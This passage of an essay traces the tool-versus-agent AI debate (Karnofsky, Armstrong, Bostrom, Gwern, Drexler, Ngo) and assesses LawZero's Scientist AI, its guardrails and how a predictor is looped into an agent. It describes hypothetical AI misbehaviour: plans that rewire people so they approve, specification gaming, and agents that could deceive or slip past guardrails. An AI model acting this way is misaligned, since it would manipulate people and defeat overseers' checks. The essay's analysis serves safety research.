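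A summary can leave out a serious harm without any intent to deceive, because every summary of a long plan omits most of it. If the designers forgot to include human autonomy among the things worth reporting, a plan that destroyed it could look excellent. If they instead scored summaries by whether people later agreed that the summaries were good, the best-scoring plan might rewire people's minds to make them agree. Asking people to compare sample summaries would not fix this, because they don't know what the underlying plans would do. Designers could train the system on toy problems and make spot checks, but Armstrong considered this weak protection for plans that affect the whole species.

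He also noticed that a tool must allow for people changing their minds partway through a plan. An agent could carry out a plan that begins with killing three people, but people following the same plan would stop after the first or second murder, so it would score badly. The plans that score well are those that nobody will want to stop until it is too late, which include both good plans and very seductive bad ones. In 2014 Armstrong added, in *Tools want to become agents*, that the best plan would probably use the most capable resource its owner has, the AI itself.

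Armstrong concluded that a tool is slightly safer than a free agent, and he preferred to work on oracles. One reader objected that Karnofsky had a transparent and much less powerful system in mind. That is a fair reading of Karnofsky, but the objection is weaker now that developers build AI from large neural networks whose reasoning is hard to inspect.

### Bostrom on powerful search

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the search for a plan can be dangerous in itself. He warned that a powerful search may find a solution that satisfies the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. In one of his examples, an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. It instead produced a crude radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. Bostrom also warned that the search process might start to plan, for instance by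 working out how to get more computing power.

*Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a reading-group discussion of the book, paraphrases the argument as the claim that a strong enough search is more or less a goal. It also argues, as a counterexample, that someone running an ordinary constraint solver can be pretty sure no agent will emerge partway through.

Both points can be right. An ordinary solver searches a space that its programmer has described completely, whereas a general planning tool would search through nearly everything a person could do. Bostrom's argument applies to calculating A, which tools and agents both do. Showing A to a person therefore helps only if that person can recognise a bad plan, which depends on the summary.

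### Karnofsky's rejoinder and change of mind

In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky took up a harder case than Google Maps and sketched how developers might make an approximation of AIXI safe and useful by running it as a tool. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. It averages over every program that might be generating its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, and that those programs might represent the world in terms that nobody can read.

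Karnofsky agreed that this sounded very difficult in the abstract, but said that ordinary software had repeatedly overcome the problem. Google Maps does not work the way a driver thinks either, yet drivers understand its display. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and would be much harder to interpret. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good interfaces for seeing the reasons for its recommendations. He accepted that advanced AI might need a different approach from normal software, and asked for examples of existing algorithms that people could not develop as tools.

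Deep learning changed Karnofsky's mind. By 2016 he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. In its *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He also thought that reinforcement learning and deep learning made the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to achieve. He had once guessed that AI experts were unworried because they had something like the tool-agent distinction in mind, but he gave up that guess as he got to know the field (Karnofsky 2016, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*).

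Karnofsky still saw some potential in tools, but also a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible. So he largely withdrew his prediction about how people would build AI, along with one of his reasons for thinking tools safer than agents, that people could see how tools worked. He did not say that tools are no safer.

The prediction was doubtful from the start because, as Yudkowsky had pointed out, most software never asks permission. Computers reallocate memory, cars apply stability control and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Participants in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, were still divided. One thought development was clearly heading towards agents. Another thought both camps had been fairly wrong, because single systems had become useful for so many things while remaining "extremely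 non-agentic". The second judgement was soon outdated, as by early 2025 Bengio and colleagues were describing the leading companies as focused on building generalist agents.

### Rebuilding the tool from probabilities

Scientist AI leaves out more than Karnofsky's tool, which has a parameter to maximise and returns the action that maximises it. Scientist AI's Predictor has no such parameter and no step that recommends an action, but a user can easily add both.

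Suppose a user has three plans for reaching a goal and asks the Predictor how likely each is to succeed and how likely it is to cause serious harm. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Success | Serious harm | With a 5% harm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | Blocked |
| B | 70% | 1% | Allowed |
| C | 60% | 0.1% | Allowed |

A short program can sort the plans by their chance of success and display A at the top. That is Karnofsky's tool, rebuilt from six probabilities. Add a line that carries out the top plan automatically, and the whole system is an agent, although nobody has altered the Predictor. If the program also has a guardrail that blocks any plan with more than a 5% chance of serious harm, it rejects A and carries out B. (This is simpler than the guardrail in the 2026 design.)

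The sorting rule reflects the user's goal. Suppose it subtracts w times the chance of harm from the chance of success, where w is how bad a serious harm is compared with how good success is. Without the guardrail, A ranks first if w is below about 1.05, B if w is between about 1.05 and 11, and C if w is higher. Someone would still have to choose w even if the Predictor were perfectly accurate.

The guardrail is only as reliable as the Predictor's harm estimates. If the Predictor put A's risk at 4% instead of 20%, A would pass the check and the program would carry it out. Such mistakes matter more in a large search. If the Predictor wrongly clears one dangerous plan in a thousand, a user who checks three plans will seldom encounter a mistake. A program that checks a million dangerous plans will let about a thousand through and rank the ones most likely to succeed highest. Bostrom's worry about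 search therefore still applies, even if the Predictor has no goal.

Small risks also add up. If the risks are independent, an agent that carries out 100 plans as risky as B has about a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once, even though each plan is well within the limit.

The user must also leave the guardrail in place, because deleting it might take only one line of code and would put A back at the top.

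Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2025 plan that people could convert Scientist AI in this way. They describe a user who, deliberately or not, builds a system that repeatedly queries it about what an agent would do to achieve a goal, then carries out the answers. If the system also feeds new observations back in, it could gain situational awareness. This is essentially the master program Tallinn described in 2011.

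Their remedy is the guardrail, which they say must be at least as capable as the system it guards. They add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international treaties. A company that runs the guardrail on its own servers can impose it on customers, but the guardrail does not bind the company itself or anyone who steals the model.

### How readers received Bengio's 2023 proposal

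Two years before that plan, Bengio had been more optimistic. In *AI Scientists* (2023), he proposed systems that would build theories and answer questions while people decided what to do. He argued that this would completely avoid the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI's goals match human ones. He suggested banning powerful autonomous systems, which he called "executives", unless someone had proved them safe. He acknowledged that getting people, companies and countries to respect such a ban was still an unsolved political problem.

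A day later, a LessWrong user reposted the essay, said its structure was very similar to older tool AI proposals, and recommended Gwern's essay as the best response. Several commenters were encouraged that such a prominent researcher took the danger seriously. One thought Bengio was roughly where Karnofsky had been ten years earlier, and hoped similar arguments would persuade him. Another thought the step from such a system to an agent looked tiny, perhaps no harder than putting the system inside something like AutoGPT, which runs a language model in a loop.

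One commenter asked whether safety was supposed to come from the system's inability to act or from its lack of any drive to cause harm. The 2025 plan relies on both. The commenter also asked whether the system could write large programs that people would run after only a brief review, in which case its inability to act for itself would hardly matter.

A later critic on LessWrong raised a problem that remains even if nobody builds a loop. If someone asked Scientist AI how to cure cancer, its answer could include building an agent to do the work. The Predictor would not write that answer itself, but a person or another model could propose the plan and have the Predictor estimate its chance of success. If an agent were the most reliable way to find a cure, the correct probability would be high, and the plan might look much like A in the table. The scaffold could also have the Predictor estimate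 the risk of harm, but the Predictor would then have to forecast the behaviour of an agent that does not yet exist and might be more capable than any in its data.

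## Can systems without agency compete? Gwern and Drexler

Tallinn showed how little code separates a tool from an agent. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argued that people will have strong reasons to write that code, because agents are worth more money and learn better. The claim about learning is more serious for LawZero because Scientist AI offers only predictions, and if the claim is right, a system that never acts will make worse predictions than one that does.

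### The cost of a person in the loop

Suppose an AI spends an hour on a job and a person spends another hour checking the result. However fast the AI becomes, the job still takes at least an hour, so the process can never run more than twice as fast as before. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law:

largest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of the time taken by the step that stays the same)

The benefit of removing the human check grows as the AI gets faster. If the AI's work and the check each take an hour, skipping the check cuts the job from two hours to one. Once the AI needs only six minutes, skipping it cuts the job from 66 minutes to six, making it eleven times as fast.

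Gwern's main example is high-frequency trading, where such a delay would cripple a firm. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

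YouTube's recommendations are a more awkward example for LawZero. The company switched from a system that predicted the next video to one trained by reinforcement learning. The work's lead author called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said the benefit came from considering the later effects of each recommendation. LawZero's consequence-invariance rule forbids this kind of training.

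Gwern accepted that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once could slow the spread of agents. In late 2021 Gwern thought the argument that agents would outcompete systems without agency had held up well, and pointed to the US military's retreat from promises that a person would always authorise a drone's actions.

### Choosing what to learn from

The second half of the essay is about intelligence. An engineer might want to know, to the nearest kilogram or so, the load at which a metal part breaks. The answer is between 0 and 1,000 kilograms. In each test, she puts a load on a new copy of the part and records whether it breaks.

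If she picks the loads at random, she needs roughly 1,000 tests before the nearest load on either side of the breaking point is typically about a kilogram away. But if she chooses each load after seeing the last result, she can start at 500 kilograms, go to 750 if the part survives or 250 if it breaks, and keep halving the range. Ten tests narrow it to just under a kilogram.

In general, reducing the error to ε (as a fraction of the range) takes about 1/ε random tests but only about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. Finding the breaking point to the nearest gram would take about a million random tests or 20 chosen ones. The saving comes from using each result to choose the next test. Spacing the loads evenly in advance doesn't help much, since testing loads a kilogram apart also takes about 1,000 tests.

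This is an unusually favourable case, with one unknown number and no noise. Gwern also cites ordinary experiments in which adaptive designs improve on an even allocation by 50% or more, a useful gain but far less than a hundredfold.

Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of machine learning. A network can choose which parts of an input to examine and how long to keep computing. Another program can choose the network's training examples or design. The advantage is greatest when good results are rare. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself.

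LawZero can accept much of this list. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers could in principle use reinforcement learning even to tune Scientist AI's training settings, as long as the process stayed inside the computer and used a fixed dataset. Their training methods can also concentrate on theories that the network approximates poorly. The disagreement is about choices whose results the system observes in the outside world.

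### Can an agent always imitate a tool?

Gwern also offered a short proof that agents must be at least as good as tools. An agent can turn itself into a tool by doing nothing except answering, so it can always match the tool, and it can do better where acting helps. Gwern added the conditions that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting and must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile.

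This is correct for the best possible agent and the best possible tool, because adding options can't lower the best available score. But training won't necessarily find the best agent. With limited data and computing power, a developer might get a better predictor by training only for prediction.

The proof also depends on what the score measures. In the earlier bank example, a forecaster optimized only for accuracy could score better by causing a run that made failure 99% likely. By the proof's standard, that agent outperforms the tool. Some customers will also pay for a system because it can't act, much as a company wants an auditor with no stake in its share price. An agent that could behave like a tool doesn't give them that assurance.

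### Prediction first, experiments second

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. He agreed that agents are useful and didn't insist on involving a person in every step. But he thought most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large, fixed body of data. He estimated that this stage used 99.9% of the computing power for training GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and described the rest of the training as a light adapter.

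A share of the computing power isn't the same as a share of the value, though, and GPT-3.5 predates developers' heavy use of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and complete long tasks. Gwern had also noticed that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents very well. By 2021 Gwern thought that any capable system tends to develop agency unless someone works to prevent it, and LawZero shares that worry. Barak's argument makes it more plausible that prediction can supply most of a system's intelligence, but the predictors he described are the imitators that LawZero wants to replace.

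LawZero's own answer is to separate the choice of experiments from the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a system can turn probabilities into experimental designs without a reinforcement learning agent. A separate module can do this by listing possible experiments and scoring each one by its expected information gain, meaning how much its result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct:

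gain(e) = H(T) − Σ P(o | e) × H(T | o, e), summed over the possible results o

Here e is the experiment, T is the unknown correct theory, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H is 10 bits if 1,024 theories are equally likely and zero if one theory is certain.

Suppose each of the 1,024 theories gives a different breaking point for the metal part. Testing a load in the middle of the range leaves 512 theories whether or not the part breaks, so the test yields one bit. A load that would break the part under only one of the theories yields about 0.011 bits, because its result is almost certain in advance. The module picks the middle each time and finishes in ten tests, just as the engineer did. The Predictor only supplies probabilities, and the module can include each new result in its next question.

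So a good learner doesn't have to be an agent itself, which answers part of Gwern's case. But something still has to choose actions for the results they will produce, and the Predictor, the module and a laboratory together form an agent whose goal is knowledge. LawZero has conceded Gwern's point, but in a safer form, because people can read the goal in a line of code and nobody trains the Predictor to pursue it.

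The safer form has drawbacks. The formula has no term for harm, so it could favor releasing a virus if that might be the most informative way to study how it spreads. The module would therefore need a guardrail and probably a person to approve its choices, which brings back the delay that Gwern described. Scoring one experiment at a time can also miss a useful series of experiments whose first steps look uninformative. The 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues also requires that nobody has selected the training data adversarially, so the module that decides what data to collect needs auditing.

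### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, a model he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

Drexler gives the example of translation. A superb translation system might contain a great deal of knowledge about history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is to turn one text into another and then stop. That knowledge wouldn't make it plan for the future.

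Drexler argues that AI can gradually automate AI research because that research consists of human tasks, which AI can gradually automate. Some services would interpret a customer's request and suggest designs, while others would build, test and monitor the result. Because they can also build new services, the whole collection can eventually do almost anything. In this model, the technology improves itself without any single system having to rewrite itself.

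Drexler thought customers could still order agents as one product among many, but argued that a single general agent would offer no compelling value beyond what the services already provide. He also thought that people could guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loops. That would avoid much of the delay expected from Amdahl's law, although a supervisor outside the loop may notice a mistake only after it has happened.

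In the report, Drexler warned that services could help people build dangerous agents and strengthen bad actors. He didn't claim that services would be safe by default.

### Would the services stay separate?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) agreed that AI services would probably replace people at most difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. His main objection was that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

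Many tasks are hard to split into separate parts. While writing his critique, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. If they all needed the same general abilities, it would be more efficient to put those abilities in one system. A service that coordinated the others would also need broad knowledge and long-term plans, so it would closely resemble the agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

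Ngo also expected people to leave the decision-making loop. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy or on another AI's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The company might then connect the systems and tell them to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Shah thought services would come first because structured systems need less computing power. But he thought a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one, because deep learning systems trained end to end had repeatedly beaten those that people had divided into parts.

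In the comments on Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai asked why a planning service told to cure cancer couldn't return a plan that killed everyone. The service might stop on time and still produce such a plan. Shah replied that the dangerous goals would then be in the plan rather than the service, which seemed easier to deal with, but he couldn't say exactly why. The same problem arises when someone asks Scientist AI to assess a plan.

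Drexler revised part of his view in 2023. He wrote that he had imagined specialised systems, but language models had shown that one general technology could provide many services. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He still saw no good argument that they were worth more than organised groups of task-focused systems.

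In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which he drafted with Anthropic's Claude, Drexler proposes organising AI systems like a human institution. Competing models suggest plans, people choose among the plans, specialised systems carry out limited tasks, and others monitor the results. He also writes that systems with many components have become dominant, but his source, from February 2024, claims only that they increasingly get the best results. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first reach people as a set of services.

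LawZero and Drexler both want to keep agency in structures that people can inspect. Drexler allows reinforcement learning and agents among the components, and relies on competition, critics and narrow assignments to catch a bad one. LawZero instead relies on a single general Predictor. This avoids the problem of dividing knowledge between services, but it puts Scientist AI on the other side of Ngo's dilemma, because the component is very powerful and its safety has to be shown directly. In Drexler's design, one service might catch a flaw in another, but a flaw in the Predictor would affect every answer and the guardrail too.

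### The forecasts in 2026

Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent they tested scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

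Agents are getting better very quickly at work that people pay for. This progress and the leading companies' investment in agents trained by reinforcement learning strongly support Gwern's economic claim. The index is weaker evidence that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it doesn't compare agents with equally advanced predictors working alongside people. It also doesn't show that people have become unnecessary. The best agent in Anthropic's results still fell short of a professional on more than half of the projects, so a client would want to check each one.

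Drexler's forecast is harder to score. A freelance project has a brief and an end, so an agent that completes one is providing a service in his sense. But a single general model attempts all the projects, as Ngo and Shah would have expected. Drexler's prediction about automated research looks better. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the *80,000 Hours* podcast in April 2026, said leading companies were trying to have their current models design the next ones as soon as possible. It is still unclear whether customers will want agents with lasting, open-ended goals, and whether people will keep making the strategic decisions.

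### LawZero's guardrails and agents

Wiblin raised the practical objection that people want agents, and Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio's short-term answer is to sell safety to the companies that make agents. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would run alongside an agent, so it wouldn't have to outcompete one. Iulian Serban, who leads research and development at LawZero, said it would examine other systems' responses and history as well as their actions. Each check adds some delay, but a program can check much faster than a person can.

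Bengio's longer-term answer is to build an agent after all. He told Wiblin that in his presentations he had overemphasized the absence of agency. Once there is an honest Predictor, he said, a system can use it to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose among the actions based on those estimates.

Choosing the plan most likely to succeed without serious harm can favour the more dangerous plan. In the earlier table, plan A has a 90% chance of success and a 20% chance of serious harm, and plan B has 70% and 1%. If success and harm are independent, A has a 72% chance of succeeding safely and B about 69%. An agent that simply maximised this probability would choose A, because the rule treats a failed task and a disaster as equally bad. A separate limit on harm would correct this, and LawZero would presumably include one.

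Bengio and colleagues had already warned in their 2025 plan that choosing plans for their high probability of success might recreate the dangers of maximising a reward. In the interview, Bengio said similar mathematics could give the agent the same kind of guarantees as the Predictor. Three months later, LawZero described such agents as current research and did not include them in its published safety case.

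Critics worry that Scientist AI will come too late, because the leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio said that a Scientist AI on the scale of those models would take billions of dollars. The later Canadian and German commitments of up to C$300 million would cover only a small part. Wiblin also asked why companies weren't investing if the design might be more capable as well as safer. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. He did not promise that LawZero would be in time, but he thought the stakes justified trying.

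Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, reached a similar view of the incentives. They compared seven safety techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. The usual method of training models on human feedback was vulnerable to five. Scientist AI was clearly vulnerable to only one, a high "safety tax" (the loss of performance that developers accept in return for safety), and possibly to two others. Dung and Mai expected it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so private companies would have strong reasons to use something else. They suggested public funding, which LawZero has since begun to attract.

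Dung and Mai's comparison is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It assesses the non-agentic design of Scientist AI, which does well partly because they think a system probably has to be an agent before it can pretend to share its developers' goals. Building an agent around the Predictor might reduce the safety tax, but LawZero would then need a new argument that the agent won't deceive anyone.
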